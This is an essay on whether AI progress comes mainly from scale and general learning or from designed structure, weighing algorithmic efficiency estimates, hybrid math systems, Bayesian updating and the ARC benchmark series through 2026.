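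They then examined three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share the same training methods and data, so comparing models within a family shows how much capability comes from computation alone. They used this to estimate how much of the progress in other models came from computation, and attributed the rest to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold every year.

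The estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement, mainly because results differed between the Llama families. The researchers also had to assume that savings were the same at every scale, an assumption Gundlach's results contradict. By their central estimate, the best models would have gained about 0.3 points of capability a year with no increase in computation, compared with an actual gain of 0.55, so algorithms would account for slightly more than half of recent progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, gives a somewhat higher guess of around 60% or 80%.

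### Kaplan's statement

Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because researchers need it to discover better algorithms.

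Kaplan's evidence includes pairs of models that predict text about equally well after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds the score for GPT-4o:

| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
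|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133, 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | About the same | 127, 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137, 149 |

Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Better prediction of text therefore can't explain all recent progress. But these aren't controlled experiments. Test settings varied, and Anthropic has not published how much each new method contributed.

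OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), stresses pretraining, the other half of the process. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that the many methods in use mostly harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler task of training a predictor on a very large body of data. The two positions are compatible, because reinforcement learning improved o3 greatly, but only after pretraining had made it about as good at predicting text as GPT-4o.

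Loss and capability can also improve at different rates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. According to Radar Digital, measured capability did not speed up to match.

### Better algorithms are not special architecture

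In Kaplan's statement, "algorithmic progress" covers anything that gets more out of the same computation, including cleaner data and better training schedules, so the statement doesn't necessarily support people who said that intelligence needs a special design. A grammar or a logic would also count if it helped, but the changes with the largest measured effects contain neither.

In a *mixture of experts*, designers divide parts of a network into many smaller ones, the "experts", and the network sends each token to only a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other studies that this roughly halves the computation needed. Training, not the designers, determines what each expert does, and the division often doesn't match any category a person would choose, such as grammar or physics. The design is not a theory of the mind, although its name sounds like one.

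Models that reason at length before answering are a harder case. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though the model then uses more computation for each answer. Writing out intermediate steps resembles human thinking, and developers deliberately encourage it, but they reward the model mainly for right answers and do not supply rules for getting from one thought to the next.

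Some of the work involves even less theory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers must constantly find new ways just to keep larger collections of faster chips busy. If they succeed, efficiency appears unchanged, and the whole improvement looks like more computation. "Scale" therefore also includes a good deal of human design, as Brooks complained in his reply to Sutton's "Bitter Lesson."

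### One design for many tasks

In the 1990s, the best programs for speech, translation and Go had almost nothing in common. Engineers can now use a transformer for all of them, though they still add different parts around it:

| Task | Typical additions to the transformer |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | A step that converts sound into a chart of its frequencies over time, often followed by convolution |
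| Translation | Translated texts, and sometimes a procedure for comparing several drafts |
| Question answering | Reinforcement learning, web search and other software |
| Go and chess | The board layout and rules, and usually a tree search |

OpenAI trained its 2022 speech recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings. It has no pronunciation dictionary or separate language model, both of which IBM's system needed. The way it converts sound into frequencies reflects knowledge of hearing, but not of grammar or of what people tend to talk about.

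Skill at board games depends more on additions such as search. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a transformer to play chess without looking ahead, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games. But it had learned from positions scored by Stockfish, a chess program that searches, so its skill, like that of KataGo's network, still depended on a search that programmers had written.

This convergence is strong evidence that translation and speech recognition do not each need their own design, but weaker evidence that the transformer is the best possible design. Chipmakers and programmers have spent years optimising their products for transformers, which puts any new design at a disadvantage. Experiments like Tay's reduce this disadvantage by giving every design the same resources, but they can't remove it, because researchers also know much more about how to train transformers.

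### Systems that combine learning with logic

The best evidence for special architecture comes from mathematics. In January 2024 DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a hand-built program that deduces geometric facts. Many proofs need an extra point or line that isn't in the original problem. The language model adds one, and the deduction program works out what follows. If the proof is still incomplete, the language model adds another.

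DeepMind tested the parts separately on 30 problems from mathematical olympiads:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing proofs by itself | 0 |
| Deduction program alone | 14 |
| Deduction program with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Deduction program with the language model | 25 |

The deduction program contributed more than half of the result and had also generated the proofs used to train the language model. The combined system is the kind of hybrid Marcus recommends, and a general language model of the time could not match it.

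The hybrid systems' advantage did not last long. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a newer version of AlphaGeometry and another DeepMind hybrid, AlphaProof, together solved four of the six problems. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, working in ordinary language without a deduction program. This fits Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps at first and matters less later, although the later models also had far more computation.

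But developers kept using logic. Genewein and colleagues list recent mathematical results that include many proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. People designed the logic in Lean's checker, and mathematicians wrote by hand much of the large library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users rely on. In that respect, Lean resembles Cyc more than a neural network.

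Lenat, however, wanted Cyc's reasoning program to find conclusions by deduction, whereas Lean checks proofs that a language model can find by any method. This check makes the result trustworthy. During training, it can also be used to reward correct proofs automatically, much as the rules of Go determined the winner of AlphaGo Zero's training games.

Search can play a similar role outside mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Genewein and colleagues also cite, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, then runs and scores each version and develops the best ones further. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the design of computer chips. Without the scoring and selection, a language model would have no reliable way to identify its better proposals.

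Hybrids of this kind need a mechanical way to judge answers, such as checking whether a proof is valid or measuring a program's speed. Nobody has written a comparable checker for faithful translation or sensible advice, because its rules would have to include much of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could write down.

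## How much the cases should have changed beliefs

Researchers can compare two designs on one task, but they can't yet settle whether scaling alone can produce general intelligence. That would require scaling up a simple learning system until it either becomes generally intelligent or stops improving. Without that result, people who saw machines master speech, translation, Go and commonsense questions had to decide how much to change their minds.

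The disputed hypothesis is that a system can be generally intelligent only if its designers build in structure from a theory of the mind or of the subject matter. The rival hypothesis is that a general-purpose learning system is enough, given sufficient data and computation. That system could have a design nobody has invented yet, so someone could reject the need for built-in structure and still think that today's transformers will never be generally intelligent.

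### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much an observation should change a belief. It is simplest with odds. Someone who is 80% confident in a hypothesis gives it odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. After an observation,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose someone was 80% confident that general intelligence needs special architecture, which is odds of 4 to 1. They thought a plain learning system had a 40% chance of mastering translation if they were right and an 80% chance if they were wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 40/80, or 1/2. When such a system masters translation, their odds should halve to 2 to 1, which is 67% confidence.

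With four cases, the result depends on how much each one adds to the others:

| View of the four cases | Likelihood ratios | Final odds | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four are independent | 1/2 each | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The last three largely repeat the first | 1/2, then 0.8 three times | About 1 to 1 | 51% |
| None of the tasks needed general intelligence | 1 each | 4 to 1 | 80% |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the ratios. In these examples, the ratios matter more than the starting point. With four independent cases, someone who starts at 60% ends at 9%, and someone who starts at 90% ends at 36%. Someone who starts at 80% can end anywhere between 20% and 80%, depending on the ratios.

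### Where the ratio comes from

The ratio depends mainly on q, the probability, as it seemed before machines succeeded, that the task needed general intelligence. Let s be the probability that a plain learning system would have mastered the task by now if nothing ruled it out.

If general intelligence needs special architecture, plain learning can succeed only at a task that doesn't need general intelligence, so its chance of success is (1 − q) × s. If the rival is true, its chance is s. Dividing the first by the second gives

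likelihood ratio = 1 − q

Someone who thought translation had an even chance of needing general intelligence should therefore use a ratio of 1/2. Someone who was 90% sure it did should use 0.1, and a single success would take them from 80% to 29%. Rémi Coulom had said before AlphaGo that mastering Go had nothing to do with making a human intelligence, so he had almost nothing to revise when AlphaGo won.

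Under the same assumptions, the belief that translation needs general intelligence should fall more than the belief that general intelligence needs special architecture. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, general intelligence needs special architecture in 80, and translation needs general intelligence in half of those 80 and half of the other 20. When plain learning masters translation, that rules out the 40 worlds where both are true. Special architecture is still necessary in 40 of the remaining 60 worlds, so that belief falls from 80% to 67%. Translation needs general intelligence in only 10 of the 60, so that belief falls from 50% to 17%.

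So "it was never AI-complete" is more than an excuse. Someone who started with these numbers should mainly conclude that, but should also become less confident in special architecture.

The calculation also assumes that the successful system had no special architecture. This assumption is fair for neural translation but doubtful for AlphaGo, whose programmers wrote its tree search by hand. If Marcus is right that the search was a symbolic component, the ratio for Go should be close to 1.

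### Are the cases independent?

If general intelligence needs special architecture, then success at translation means that translation doesn't need general intelligence. Similar tasks then probably don't need it either, so q falls for the next task and that task's ratio moves closer to 1. In the example above, q falls from 50% to 20% after the first case, which gives the ratio of 0.8.

Three of the four real cases, speech recognition, translation and the Winograd schemas, reward a program that predicts words well. Their methods are also related. IBM's group carried its speech method over to translation, and the transformer, first tested on translation, became the basis of the systems that solved the Winograd schemas. Go is different, since AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games and used no text. The evidence is therefore closer to two cases than four. Two independent cases with a ratio of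 1/2 each would lower someone's belief from 80% to 50%, almost the same drop as from one case followed by three near-repeats.

However, the overlap between the cases is also evidence. Someone who believes special architecture is necessary should be surprised that one design handles speech, translation and question answering. This range of tasks needs its own likelihood ratio, which could be well below 1/2 for a model that can do them all at once.

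### Tasks that people chose because they could measure them

Allen Sears at DARPA could run a speech recognition contest because a computer can count the words a system gets wrong. Chollet (2019) suggests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that AI has succeeded mainly at narrow tasks because researchers could define the goal precisely enough to measure progress only on those tasks. If so, the tasks that machines mastered first were not a representative sample of what people can do. They had clear scores and many examples, so plain learning had the best chance of succeeding at them under either hypothesis.

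Anyone who looks back and picks four solved problems will find four successes, whichever hypothesis is true, so cases chosen this way are weak evidence. A fairer method is to start from an old list and count the failures too. Shapiro's 1992 list included natural language and vision, and learning systems have made great progress on both, but it also included problem solving in general, which is much harder to score.

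The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) begins *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* with failed predictions about self-driving cars. Newspapers had predicted that the cars would be common by 2020, and Elon Musk promised in 2019 that there would be more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year.

The simple model above also gives a ratio for failures. Suppose driving has an even chance of needing general intelligence, and enthusiasts gave plain learning an 80% chance of mastering it by 2020 if nothing ruled it out. They then gave failure a 20% chance. Someone who believes in special architecture would have given it a 60% chance, because plain learning cannot succeed in half the cases and still fails one time in five in the other half. The ratio is 3, so this failure would more than cancel a success with a ratio of 1/2. If the enthusiasts had given plain learning only a 30% chance,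 the ratio would be about 1.2, and the failure would hardly matter.

A missed deadline is strong evidence only against people who were confident about the date. Driverless taxis started carrying passengers in several cities within a few years, with help from detailed maps and other engineered parts.

### When a forecast fails

Optimists have made at least as many bad forecasts as pessimists. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Few people think his error shows that machines will never be capable of it. The same standard should apply to pessimists' errors, because a failed forecast counts against a theory only as far as the theory implied it.

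Piet Hut seems to have guessed that Go might take a hundred years because the programs of 1997 played so badly, so AlphaGo showed only that he was poor at forecasting Go programs. Roger Schank's belief that speech recognition needed a theory of human understanding, by contrast, followed from his view of how intelligence works. When word counts turned out to be enough, that was evidence against his view of intelligence as well as his forecasting.

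It is also easy to reject an approach too broadly. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem. Their result was correct, but it applied only to that simple design, and anyone who rejected all neural networks because of it gave up on the approach that later mastered all four tasks.

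### Does a high score show the ability?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a programmer who names the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. He recommended calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it understands.

Mitchell makes the same complaint about tests. Researchers gave their benchmarks names such as "Reading Comprehension" and "General Language Understanding", so when programs scored higher than people, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were better at reading. The tests covered only limited versions of these abilities, and programs could often use shortcuts to score well.

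Chollet objects more generally that developers can "buy" skill for a program, either with prior knowledge, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or with training data. His example is a program that stores a table of situations and the right action for each. In a new situation, it finds the nearest stored one and copies its action. With unlimited practice, such a program could master any video game, but it would be useless at anything else.

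People can't acquire skill this way. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and that ability would also help them learn other things. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed planning, perception and several kinds of learning among the abilities that chess involves. Chollet answers that humans use these abilities to play chess, but a machine can play without them. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. On this definition, skill at a fixed task doesn't by itself show intelligence, and the ratio for all four cases is close to 1.

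One weakness is the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to it. For example, a doctor who took twenty years to learn medicine may be as good at diagnosing an unusual illness as one who took ten.

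The table of stored situations is also a poor model of some successes. Such a table works when practice can cover nearly every situation that will arise, but no collection of text comes close to covering every conversation. A program that replies sensibly to a sentence nobody has written before must do more than find the nearest match. In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning systems were conceptually similar to such a table, but allowed that later methods derived from them might generalise more strongly. He created a test to measure generalisation directly.

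### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s on, thought researchers misread their early successes. He called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from Bar-Hillel, the critic of machine translation. The fallacy is to believe that AI has been moving along a continuous path towards intelligence since the first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

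The comparison works because climbing has a limit. A monkey that finds taller trees gets closer to the moon but will never reach it, and nothing it learns about climbing will help it build a rocket. The two sides disagree about whether learning from data has a similar limit, so the comparison illustrates Dreyfus's conclusion without supporting it.

A defender of AI can accept that a first step proves nothing and still count it as evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a success with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 should change a belief slightly. For Dreyfus to say that a success should change nothing, the ratio would have to be exactly 1.

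Mitchell gives three examples of systems that people called first steps: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson, and GPT-3. Deep Blue and Watson fit the fallacy well, because neither led to a more general system. GPT-3 does not, because OpenAI developed later models from it by using larger transformers and further training. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2021, but GPT-3 could already attempt new tasks from a few examples, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

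Dreyfus predicted that common sense would be the unexpected obstacle on the supposed path, and for decades that prediction held up well. But his other arguments varied in quality. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert, by then a leading AI researcher at MIT, mocked the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since beaten amateurs at the game, which refutes that claim but doesn't affect the first-step argument.

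### Honest revision and moving the bar

The historian Pamela McCorduck noticed that whenever a computer managed something new, critics would say "that's not thinking". This is called the AI effect. If critics always respond this way, no success will change their minds.

Chollet replies that the critics are usually right. The intelligence that went into making the chess program was the programmers', and people who credit the program with it confuse the process with its product. This may be true, but someone who had simply raised their standard for intelligence after the program met it would say the same thing.

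One way to tell the difference is to check whether anyone stated the objection before the machine succeeded. Coulom did so for Go, as did the researchers who warned the designers of the Winograd schemas. Hofstadter did so for the schemas but not for chess, which he had expected to need general intelligence until Deep Blue played Kasparov.

An early objection is more useful if the critic specifies what would answer it. Kocijan and colleagues recall that in 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that programs be required to explain their choices in the Winograd test. Anyone can now ask a language model for such an explanation and judge it. By contrast, someone who says in advance that no test could ever show understanding is consistent, but their view can't be checked.

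The test measures a critic's record, but a late objection can still be correct. Läubli and his colleagues found a real fault in Microsoft's translations only after the company had claimed human parity, and their objection also implied how a system could overcome it.

### The ARC puzzles

Cases that neither side had yet seen provide the best check on both. Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to test learning rather than skill. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, and the solver gets three attempts to produce the exact answer. The puzzles require only what he calls core knowledge, such as object persistence, numbers up to about ten, and symmetry. He kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not solve them by hand and write the solutions into a program.

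He also predicted that a solver might search for a short program that turned each example's input into its output, written in a special language with core knowledge built in by hand. He considered that language "critical to general AI progress". Supporters of scaling expected larger general-purpose systems to acquire such knowledge from data.

OpenAI's o3 did well on the original puzzles in 2024, but the harder second set, ARC-AGI-2, seemed to restore the gap between people and AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle in the second set had been solved by at least two members of the public. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, announced that new ideas were still needed. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) argued that its theory predicted why large neural models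 kept struggling with ARC. According to that theory, such networks can recombine abstract rules reliably only with added techniques.

That month, The Decoder described both sets as effectively saturated, largely because of software that organises a model's work. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the December results, and that the winner scored 91.25%.

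Another strong entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), shows how this was possible. Its agents, built on an open language model, write programs to transform the grids, test them and revise the answers. They scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Chollet was right that solvers would write programs, but he had expected people to supply the core knowledge, and here a language model trained on general data writes the programs.

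Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system closer to his original design. It has no neural network and searches for short programs with the help of hand-made pattern detectors. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combining it with the neural system that had won in 2025 with 24% raised the score to 31.53%. So built-in structure saved a lot of computation and added something the neural system lacked, though agents using a language model later scored far higher.

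*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, goes further and concludes that high scores require both representations built from reusable parts and an ability to learn how to learn. The success of systems with these features shows that they help, but it can't show that every other approach would fail. Even if the features are necessary, training may produce them without anyone designing them.

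### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. A player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. The best score at launch was 0.51%, and by July it had risen to only 7.78%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

That score was low largely because of how the organisers ran the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up discarded the model's earlier reasoning as a game went on. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condense long histories, its score tripled. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The official score therefore understated the model's ability, which is the opposite of the error Mitchell had warned about.

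Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) added more structure in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, making models work "like physicists". The model had to write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without further training. The result is good evidence for designed structure, since the researchers took their method from a theory of how people investigate the world.

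The next model needed less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% when the model could use OpenAI's memory features, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote itself. The model described the games in a compact symbolic shorthand that it invented as it played. This resembles the pattern in Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", where designed structure helps until a more capable learning system can do the same work. The memory features are still designed structure, but they contain no theory of games or physics.

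ARC Prize also reported that it had wrongly expected machines to need many more actions than people, even in games the machines solved. With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This matters for Chollet's definition because each action is a small piece of experience, so the model needed less experience within the games. But the count leaves out what the model learned in training, which is vastly more than any person has read, and counting that training as experience would change the comparison greatly.

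The original puzzles lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so by 2026 another saturated benchmark should not have surprised either side much. ARC Prize now plans a fourth version about inventing new ideas.

It is hard to accuse ARC Prize of moving the bar on the third version of its test, because it said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The accusation is stronger for the original puzzles. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a human-level solver would amount to a way of programming an AI for a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he warned that his claims might "prove fully incorrect". A critic can now say that they did. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that ARC may measure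 aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. That would weaken both the evidence for scaling from the high scores and the evidence against it from the earlier low ones.

### Mathematics

In 2026, AI helped solve two of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers see the same abilities in this work as in their games, including planning, memory and exploration.

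Several sceptics had expected the opposite. One essay predicted that larger language models would disappoint and remain weak at abstract reasoning, and Marcus predicted that systems without detailed internal models would never overcome GPT-2's faults. Gwern, however, had expected reasoning to improve with scale. These forecasts followed fairly directly from each side's view of what learning can do, so the results are evidence for or against those views.

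These cases also weaken the argument that developers can buy any skill with data. No collection of text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a program to copy. A defender of Chollet could answer that mathematics allows almost unlimited practice, because a computer can check each attempt, and that people had already stated both problems precisely.

In 2021, before the proofs, Mitchell also listed solving complex mathematical problems, along with chess, Go and translation, among the things that are hard for people but relatively easy for machines. Someone who agreed with her then can consistently say that the proofs reveal less about general intelligence than their fame suggests. But a Millennium Prize problem is far harder than anything machines could solve in 2021, so only someone who had expected success on that scale can call it no surprise at all.

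### Robots and new ideas

Mitchell's list comes from Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He observed that it is easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. He argued that movement had been evolving for far longer than reasoning, so people are unaware of how much skill it takes. LeCun's remark that language is easy implies a similar prediction. Supporters of scaling expected one general design to eventually learn to control bodies as well.

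In 2021 Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as long-promised technologies that had proved much harder to build than many people expected. Language models can now hold conversations, but LeCun pointed out in January 2026 that there were still no household robots. Moravec's paradox, the idea that things people do without much thought are among the hardest for machines, therefore fits robots better than conversation, which Mitchell had included among those things.

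The lack of household robots is only weak evidence that a special architecture is needed, though. A robot can't practise a task millions of times in a few days, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go, so robots may lack experience rather than the right design. Mitchell also borrowed Marcus's more demanding example of charades, which requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. She considered these abilities far beyond any AI of the time.

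Open-ended research, including research on AI itself, is a harder test of invention than a famous problem, because nobody has stated the question precisely beforehand. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers think leading systems can now work through open problems exhaustively once people have formalised them. Their fourth set of tests, planned for early 2027, is meant to show whether machines can also create new ideas.

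High scores there would count against Hassabis's view that one or two breakthroughs are still missing. Low scores would fit his view, but we still wouldn't know whether the missing part is a special architecture, a better general method or more training.
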